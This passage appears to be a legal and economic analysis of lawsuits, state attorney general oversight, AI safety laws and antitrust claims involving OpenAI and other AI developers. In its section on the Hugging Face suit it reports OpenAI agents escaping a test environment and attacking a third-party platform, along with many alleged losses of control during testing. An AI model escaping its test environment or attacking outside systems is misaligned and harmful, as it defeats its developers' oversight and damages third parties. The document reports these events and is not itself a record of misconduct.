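The effect on fundraising is harder to establish than OpenAI's complaints suggest. SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the same month that the judge refused the injunction, and the restructuring closed with the suit still pending. Investors may have demanded a discount. If they saw a 2% chance that a court would undo the restructuring and destroy a third of the company's value, the discount would have been about 0.7%, or $270 million on $40 billion, which is small compared with the loss from a halt.

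### Time limits and hidden breaches

Time limits on lawsuits exist partly to stop people from holding a claim until it is worth more, which Savitt accused Musk of doing. Wazzan's formula would have rewarded Musk for waiting because it multiplies by OpenAI's current value. In early 2023, when OpenAI was worth $29 billion, the formula would have given him less than $4 billion. A donor who can claim a share of the eventual value of a charity's business has little reason to object early, while insiders could still easily change course.

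The time limit did little to shorten this dispute. OpenAI raised it twice before the trial, and the judge refused both times to end the case on that ground because the parties disagreed about what had happened and when. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* covers the second refusal, in January 2026. OpenAI spent 21 months in litigation before the jurors rejected the claims after two hours. A time limit that depends on what the plaintiff knew protects a company from losing an old claim, but the company still has to defend against it.

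Musk responded that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities as long as they kept quiet for a few years, according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. This misstates the rule. The statute of limitations does not run against someone who neither knew nor should have known of the breach, and the jurors rejected his account of what he knew. The evidence of his early suspicions, including his own tweet, was public.

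Musk's objection is stronger when applied to breaches that happen gradually. OpenAI created a capped-profit arm in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and removed the caps on investors' profits in its 2025 restructuring. A donor who sued in 2019 would have heard that the nonprofit was still in charge and that the caps protected the mission. By the time the change was unmistakable, it was too late to sue over its beginning. This can benefit insiders who move slowly and reassure donors at each stage, even if they hide nothing.

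Courts could treat each major step as a new breach with its own deadline for suing, which would let donors challenge the latest step without reopening the first. That would also give a rival a new chance to sue at every financing. Another option is to rely on the state attorney general, who may have longer to sue. California allows its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, and a donor's delay doesn't shorten that period.

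## State attorneys general as outside challengers

A state attorney general has more time to sue than a donor like Musk, does not have to prove that a particular gift carried conditions, and can demand a charity's records before filing a suit. Musk failed to stop OpenAI's restructuring in court, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to sign commitments before they let the restructuring go ahead.

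### Why charities answer to a public official

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue for what they have lost. English law gave the job of protecting charities to the Crown's attorney general centuries ago, and American states kept the arrangement. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

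Letting every beneficiary sue would also invite some to hold up a charity's plans until they were paid, whereas an attorney general can settle on everyone's behalf and can't keep the money. Apart from the attorney general, the main people who can sue are the charity's own directors. In 1964 California's Supreme Court let a minority of trustees sue when the majority planned to turn their osteopathic college into an ordinary medical school. That right is of little use at OpenAI because most of the Foundation's directors also run the company they would be suing.

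OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could demand documents and ask a judge to block the restructuring, but neither could block it just by withholding approval. Still, few investors would buy shares while two states were asking courts to cancel the transaction that created those shares, so an objection alone might have stopped it.

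These powers apply only to charities. Anthropic and SpaceX are ordinary businesses in this respect, so a state that wants to challenge them has to use its consumer laws or its new AI laws. Bonta did this in January 2026, when he began investigating sexual images that people had made with Grok without the subjects' consent.

### The first plan and the campaign against it

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and coordinated with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

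On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month another coalition, Not For Private Gain, published an open letter to both attorneys general. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and Oliver Hart, the economist behind the theory of amoral drift. They argued that control of the company was the nonprofit's main means of pursuing its mission, so no price could make up for selling that control.

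On 5 May 2025, OpenAI abandoned the part of its restructuring plan that critics disliked most, the removal of nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI nevertheless told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition rested on serious misconceptions.

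The campaigners had no legal right to a hearing, so they could only try to persuade two officials who did have power. Jennings had started her review six months before the petition, so the campaign didn't cause it. The campaign may have made approval of the first plan politically harder, and it gave both offices ready-made legal arguments.

Some critics also opposed the revised plan. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked both officials to reject a version that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and both states announced on 28 October that they would not object.

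### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's commitments appear in Delaware's Statement of No Objection and in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. The two documents mostly overlap, but California's is more detailed, so the table follows it except in entries that mention Delaware.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | How the states can check or respond |
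|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and can remove them, while it holds a special class of shares | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes this right |
| Major decisions | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue shares that vote on directors | California gets the same notice of a change to the mission; Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes |
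| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore investors' returns | The rule is in the company's charter, but no outsider regularly reviews decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays at the Foundation and can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow | California receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and advance notice if its authority changes |
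| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see | Anyone can compare the two lists of directors |
| Foundation's board | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Anyone can compare the two lists of directors |
| Company's board | A majority of directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees | The company's board decides who counts as independent |
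| Foundation's resources | The company gives it research, technology and staff time without charge | The Foundation's board settles disputes over what it reasonably needs |
| Users | OpenAI keeps taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | The agreement sets no standard |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly on its mission every year; its senior managers meet Bonta's office quarterly, and Foundation directors are available twice a year | Bonta's office would notice a missed meeting |
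| Location | Both headquarters stay in California, unless the boards' duties require otherwise | California gets 21 days' notice of a move |

OpenAI also promised to keep the nonprofit's mission unchanged, to publish the charter that guides its work, and to train directors who sit on both boards in the duties they owe to each.

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can cancel it alone. It sets no fines, so he would normally have to ask a judge to order compliance. Nobody else can enforce it, so an employee who learned that the directors had weighed investors' returns when approving a risky model could only tell Bonta, who would decide whether to act.

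Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. If he learned that the company had hidden a material fact, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. This condition is useful because a company that hides something to win approval risks losing it.

The 21-day notice is weaker than it looks, because the attorneys general took more than a year to review the original transaction and California might have only three weeks to decide whether to sue over the next one. It helps that the period doesn't begin until OpenAI has supplied every material fact, and that the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost of any experts Bonta hires for the review.

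### Enforcement or hold-up?

The two states announced their decisions nine weeks before SoftBank's December deadline for the restructuring, which gave the attorneys general leverage that a private party could have used to demand money. Jennings and Bonta took no payment, except that California secured a right to reimbursement for future review costs.

Hold-up doesn't have to involve cash, though, so the strength of the states' case matters. Their case against the first plan looks strong. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to a charitable purpose, so the states didn't need to prove what Musk and Altman had said to each other in 2015. Making OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control is therefore best understood as enforcement rather than hold-up.

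By October 2025 OpenAI had dropped that plan, so the states had a weaker case, and the deadline was closer. If the final terms contain any hold-up, it is most likely in the promise about headquarters. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta says that his office "secured concessions", and he lists OpenAI's commitment to remain in California alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. The agreement also mentions jobs and tax revenue. These local terms benefit Californians, while OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit everyone.

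Bonta could reply that he can supervise a company more easily when its managers and records are nearby. OpenAI's promise to stay is also loose, since it can leave if the boards' duties require it. Delaware's politicians were pleased for similar reasons. Governor Matt Meyer said he was proud that OpenAI would continue to call the state home (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025), and Senator Chris Coons praised the deal for reinforcing Delaware's position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Attorneys general who want to keep a company in their state may prefer a compromise to a lawsuit that drives it away.

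Most of the other terms require little of OpenAI beyond what it already did. For example, the agreement describes the safety committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice". These terms make hold-up less likely, but they also mean the review added less discipline than one would expect from the number of conditions.

### Critics who wanted more

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome much better than the first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition considers the rule on safety decisions the most important concession. That rule is narrower than what it replaced, since *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that before the restructuring, at least in theory, no decision was subject to profit pressure. Directors can now weigh profit when they decide what to charge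 schools, who can license a model or whether to sell advertising, unless someone persuades them that the question concerns safety or security.

The same article objects to letting the company's board judge its own members' independence. A chief executive could recruit friends whom the other directors then declare independent, and Bonta would have trouble proving a breach because the agreement defines independence by the board's opinion.

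Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, by dismissing Altman in 2023, but reversed itself within a week. That history supports Weissman's doubts, but it also shows how hard it would be for a state to solve the problem by imposing conditions, since directors may be unwilling to use the powers an attorney general gives them.

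Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff also attacked the agreement, saying that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Bonta had not tried to do so, and the agreement did not block Musk's suit because it leaves both sides' rights in other cases untouched.

### The conditions after one year

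OpenAI met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics of the company, notes that the appointment came about six weeks early and that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, including the two who joined in July, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince.

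The critics have a stronger case on conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally own shares. Their shares alone don't prove that OpenAI overpaid. According to the report card, Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The agreement requires conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't forbid such contracts or require OpenAI to tell Bonta about them.

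Some of the critics' claims go beyond the agreement's text. The report card says that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. It actually requires the company to supply the resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, so the Foundation would not breach it by asking for very little. The report card also criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The agreement preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so rewording a description of it elsewhere would not be a breach.

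### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). None of them had a restructuring to approve, so they could not withhold approval to press OpenAI to comply.

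Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri's reply that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

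The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, so Bonta could have brought the same claims without having reviewed the restructuring. The 2025 agreement was supposed to make a dispute like this less likely, because OpenAI promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. He now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the agreement didn't get him the information when he most needed it.

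The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californian customers, they would owe $5 billion. Any money the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect, much as Musk's original damages claim would have. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid that problem and probably matter more.

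The suit is hard to describe as hold-up. Bonta must prove his case to get the court-ordered changes and surrendered profits he seeks, and filing the suit didn't stop any release. The suit also runs against the state's financial interests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

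### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, a week after Anthropic did (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

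Another group of attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's public offering because state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of the shares through pooled funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, argued in Fortune (2026) that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed its governance risks.

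All these challengers turned to the SEC because the 2025 conditions give the states little control over a listing. OpenAI can sell ordinary shares without notifying Bonta as long as the sale doesn't change who controls the company or weaken the Foundation's rights. If investors insisted on terms that did either, the company would have to give him 21 days' notice, and he could go to court while the bankers were trying to sell the shares. Even a weak objection would then give him considerable bargaining power, as it would a shareholder, but he would have to justify his demands publicly.

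### State AI laws and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A developer that breaks these rules or misleads the public about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.0025% of SoftBank's $40 billion commitment to OpenAI. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

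New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets only the attorney general sue. Its reporting period is shorter, at 72 hours, and its maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeated violations.

Barring private lawsuits under these laws prevents people from filing a weak claim just before a developer raises money and offering to drop it for a payment. But victims of a broken safety promise can't sue under these laws either, even with overwhelming evidence.

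The reporting duty also has gaps. Under SB 53 as signed, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on the second category, and lawyers could argue for years over whether that category applies.

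Outsiders rarely learn about critical incidents unless an employee tells them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. An employee punished for reporting can sue for a protective order and recover lawyers' fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

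An engineer outside the safety team does not get this protection. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reports something she reasonably believes to be illegal, but an alarming test result may not involve anything illegal. New York's general law is broader because it also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In each case the employee sues over what happened to her job. She can't ask the judge to stop the release, so she can't seek payment for letting it go ahead. She also gets no share of the penalties the attorney general collects. The SEC, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it recovers in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee who knows that a prospectus misstates a developer's safety record therefore has a financial reason to contact the SEC, while one who knows only that a model is dangerous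 would be reporting it at her own risk, mostly for other people's benefit.

### Whether an attorney general will act

Attorneys general choose their cases, and a citizen who thinks they have ignored a breach usually can't make them sue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta refused Elon Musk permission to sue OpenAI in the state's name. Refusing a competitor was reasonable, but Bonta could have refused a disinterested applicant just as easily.

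Bonta's office also supervises more than 100,000 registered charities and handles the state's other legal work. Eight of its lawyers appear with him on the OpenAI complaint, and OpenAI can hire far more. Delaware needed an outside bank and outside counsel to review one transaction. The clause requiring the Foundation to pay for experts is sensible, but it covers only reviews that follow a 21-day notice, not routine checks on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

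Most states elect their attorneys general, so their priorities change. Elections can encourage them to act, since suing an unpopular AI company may win votes, and officials from both parties have pursued OpenAI. Elections can also lead them to choose cases that attract attention over less visible ones, such as a challenge to a director's independence. An attorney general who approved a restructuring also has a reason to hesitate before accusing the company of breaking its conditions, because people may ask why the attorney general accepted them.

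The federal government could narrow these powers too. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Such efforts threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than they threaten charity law or the unfair competition law behind Bonta's suit, because those older laws don't single out AI.

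## Competition suits by rivals and users

People harmed by violations of competition law can sue, as can attorneys general. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A customer or rival who proves a loss from such an agreement collects three times the amount and can ask a judge to end the agreement.

Tripling damages makes weak claims more attractive along with strong ones. A rival with a 5% chance of proving a $100 million loss has an expected award of $15 million instead of $5 million. Judges therefore require plaintiffs to show more than a violation of the law and a loss.

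### Harm that counts

The extra requirement, known as antitrust injury, comes from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, took over bowling centres that had failed to pay their debts to it. Rival centres sued for three times the income they would have earned if those centres had closed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must prove "injury of the type that the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". The rivals had not met this requirement, because they lost income from continued competition.

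The U.S. Supreme Court (1986) later extended the rule to plaintiffs seeking an injunction instead of money, in a meatpacker's suit against a merger of two of its competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atlantic Richfield Company v. USA Petroleum Company* (1990) applied it to a petrol retailer that had lost sales to a rival's low prices. The retailer had no claim unless the prices were predatory, meaning low enough to drive competitors out so that the survivor could charge more later.

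The rule can also exclude companies with a real grievance. The publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg sued Google over lost traffic, which they blamed partly on the AI summaries above its search results. In October 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed their amended complaints. According to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, he wrote that he was not unsympathetic, but found that the publishers lacked standing to challenge Google's power in the search market.

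### X and xAI against Apple and OpenAI

Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court on 25 August 2025. Apple had built ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, and the plaintiffs allege that the deal was exclusive and shut out rivals such as Grok. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that they also accuse Apple of pushing X and competing chatbots down its App Store rankings and are seeking billions of dollars. Apple dismissed the accusations as speculation.

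Suppose xAI lost $250 million in Grok subscriptions because of Apple's deal with OpenAI. If iPhone owners could easily use either chatbot and most preferred ChatGPT, xAI would have no antitrust injury. If $100 million of the loss came from people who would have chosen Grok but found only ChatGPT in Apple's features, xAI could claim that $100 million, and if it won, the court would triple the award to $300 million.

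Much of the case therefore depends on whether the deal was exclusive. OpenAI says it wasn't, and asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. X and SpaceXAI (the press's current name for xAI) replied in October 2026 that only a jury could decide whether the deal was exclusive and how much of the market it closed to others (Koenig, 2026). Judge Mark Pittman has set the jury trial for 15 March 2027, 60 days later than planned, and told both sides to expect it to last three or four days at most. He still has to rule on OpenAI's request before then.

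Apple reached a confidential settlement with Musk's companies, and their claims against it ended for good on 14 September 2026. The court refused to let OpenAI see the terms because they weren't relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

Without knowing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether the suit disciplined Apple or just extracted concessions for Musk's companies. If Apple agreed to let iPhone owners choose among several chatbots, the suit benefited consumers, including those who dislike Grok, but if it paid cash or moved Grok up its rankings, only Musk's companies gained.

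The settlement also put OpenAI in a more difficult position. Under American antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy is liable for three times the total loss, minus what the others paid to settle. If Apple had paid $50 million and a jury then found a loss of $1 billion, OpenAI would owe $2.95 billion. This rule lets a rival settle with one defendant for a small sum and press the last one harder, even when its claim is weak.

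### The competition claims left in California

Musk's California case against OpenAI continued after the jury found that he had sued over its charitable purpose too late. He and xAI also allege that OpenAI pressed investors in its 2024 financing not to fund its rivals. That could cause antitrust injury, since a developer that can't raise money competes less and its customers lose a choice. But if an investor turned xAI down because OpenAI looked like a better investment, xAI lost the money through ordinary competition, which isn't antitrust injury.

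In March 2025 the judge declined to order OpenAI to stop any such practice while the case continued. The mediation also covers these claims, and Musk and OpenAI might trade them for the Texas case.

### Subscribers as plaintiffs

Customers have less reason than rivals to sue over healthy competition, because they benefit when a developer improves its product or cuts its price, while rivals lose.

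Eleven ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in 2025 over its cloud contract with OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, which relays a Reuters report, they allege that Microsoft used its investment to make OpenAI rely on Microsoft's servers, and that the resulting shortage of computing power made subscriptions more expensive and worse. They want refunds going back to November 2022 and a ban on similar restrictions. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes innovation and competition. Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* shows that Microsoft asked for dismissal in December 2025 and that the parties were also disputing whether the case belonged in arbitration.

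OpenAI isn't a defendant in that suit, though the subscribers are challenging a contract it signed. OpenAI's other owners had little reason to complain about the terms once Microsoft had agreed to them, but customers who paid for the result can still object. Suits like this could limit what an investor extracts in return for its money or consent.

### Suing developers for slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

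In the suit described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would force them to, subscribers get less for their money. They say the companies took a "shortcut" by substituting collective restraint for individual responsibility. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

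The law entitles the subscribers to triple damages if they win, and they could also ask a judge to forbid the coordination. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, their combined loss would be $600 million. The court would triple that to $1.8 billion, or $36 each, which is far too little for anyone to sue alone.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, as its parent does with many shareholder claims. Koenig reported in October that the users urged the judge to refuse. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused. The ruling keeps all four companies in one case but doesn't decide whether they had any agreement with one another.

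OpenAI was now defending itself against a state attorney general who accused it of acting recklessly and subscribers who accused it of agreeing to slow down.

### Did the four companies agree to anything?

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so the companies can argue that endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone to anything. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Musk replied "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. His reply is weak evidence of a contract because it doesn't mention how much any company would slow down, when it would start or how anyone would check. In the publishers' case against Google, which involved a different kind of claim, Judge Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement".

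The plaintiffs also rely on a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They can argue that if slowing down alone is against a company's interest, several companies slowing down together must have had an understanding.

Judges sometimes accept this kind of reasoning. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling in which a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casinos that had used the same pricing software. The court relied partly on claims that the casinos had set prices against their individual interests and partly on claims that they had pooled private data. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California rejected a similar suit over Las Vegas casinos, although the allegations differed somewhat.

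The plaintiffs would have stronger evidence if the companies had started to monitor one another. Amodei and others want a slowdown that developers can verify, because otherwise none would trust the rest. But verification would give a plaintiff the written terms that the September posts lack.

### Is safety a defence?

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. An agreement to stop releasing models looks a lot like a limit on output, as Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* some months before the subscribers sued.

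Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence may fail. In the 1970s, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept a safety defence in an AI case, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

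Altman replied to Amodei that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work. Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also say that companies can collaborate on safety without one. The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees about joint tests and shared warnings, but considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, and the plaintiffs can cite that request as a sign that he saw the antitrust risk.

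The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that courts have sometimes judged professional standards more leniently when a professional body issued them, they corrected a market failure and they didn't directly affect price or output. A shared test for dangerous abilities might qualify. A pause would fail the last condition because it deliberately delays products.

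### Did subscribers lose anything?

The plaintiffs must also show an antitrust injury. Getting a worse product because rivals stopped competing would qualify, but they have to prove that it happened. They sued so soon after the essay that a slowdown could hardly have affected anyone's subscription yet, so a claim about future harm would fit the facts better than one for damages.

Suits by Google's search users show how hard it can be to prove such claims. In January 2026 Judge Rita Lin let one proceed because the users had plausibly alleged that they would have had more search engines to choose from without Google's deals with browser and phone companies (Bloomberg Law, *Google Must Face Another Search Antitrust Case by Consumers*, 2026). Months later she threw out a similar suit because those users had no evidence that better options would have existed (Eslinger, *Google Shakes Suit Over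 Search Engine Default Agreements*, 2026).

AI subscribers might find it easier to prove harm if a developer had finished a model and withheld it under an agreement with its rivals, because they could compare that model with the one they were using. If the developers had agreed not to train the model at all, nobody could say how good it would have been. An agreement that stopped development earlier would therefore leave developers less exposed to damages, though perhaps no less exposed to an injunction.

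### Penalties for restraint

The plaintiffs say that each company is free to slow down alone. Anthropic has said that a lone pause would mostly change which developer is in front. Suppose that a three-month pause would cost a developer $5 billion if it paused alone, because customers would switch, and $1 billion if its rivals paused too. If it values the extra safety at $2 billion, it will pause only with the others. If the joint pause also carries a 30% chance of paying $4 billion in damages, its expected cost rises to $2.2 billion, and the developer keeps going. The risk of a suit can have this effect even if no suit succeeds or is ever filed.

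Public benefit status, which helps directors defend a costly delay against shareholders, gives them no protection against customers who say that rivals conspired.

This chilling effect may predate the suit. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of antitrust enforcement, cites a 2025 joint safety test by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models they had already released. Antitrust concerns may have kept the companies from testing unreleased models, though they could have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

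But developers may also want to slow down for selfish reasons. Four leading companies that agreed to release models less often could spend less on computing power and keep charging the same prices. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* quotes the French developer Mistral as saying that some incumbents are using the moment to consolidate their position. The threat of a suit is useful against such a cartel, but an outsider may not be able to tell a cartel from a sincere safety pact from the agreement alone. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

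The legal risk depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on that model, and rivals pause work on similar ones, until someone fixes the problem. He sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but serious risk if the companies sign a pact. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

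A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. Congress isn't close to passing one, and Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would give these companies an antitrust exemption. On 29 September the White House had leading developers sign a voluntary accord on self-regulation but didn't offer them immunity. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

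The companies might settle by offering subscribers a small refund and promising not to coordinate on the pace of development. A judge could find the settlement fair to subscribers who pay $20 a month for a chatbot, but people who don't subscribe, who might want the slowdown most, would have no say.

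## Design choices that separate discipline from hold-up

The subscribers who sued over the pace of AI development needed only a paid account to file. Their suit doesn't stop any developer from releasing a model, and a judge would have to approve any settlement on behalf of all subscribers. Legislatures, judges and companies' lawyers have set different rules for other challengers.

In the settlement model, a challenger collects the value of her claim on its merits plus half of what the delay costs the company. With a possible award of $100 million and a delay that costs the company $200 million, a strong claim settles for $160 million and a weak one for $105 million. A good design choice widens the gap between those settlements, mainly by lowering what insiders pay when they have done nothing wrong.

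### Who may challenge

An ownership threshold doesn't change the settlement for shareholders who meet it. Shareholders below it can't sue, so they can't get a settlement for either the merits of their claim or the delay a suit would cause, and they lose any deterrent effect. Fortune concluded that only Musk was likely to own enough of SpaceX to bring a derivative suit, and most such suits would be against him or directors he chose.

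More usefully, a stake can make its owner share the cost of the delay she threatens. The holder of the weak claim expects to win $5 million and to spend $4 million on a trial. If she also owns about 0.5% of the company, her share of the $200 million cost of delay wipes out her expected $1 million gain, so her threat to go to trial is no longer believable. The holder of the strong claim expects $56 million after costs and would still go to trial if she owned 20%.

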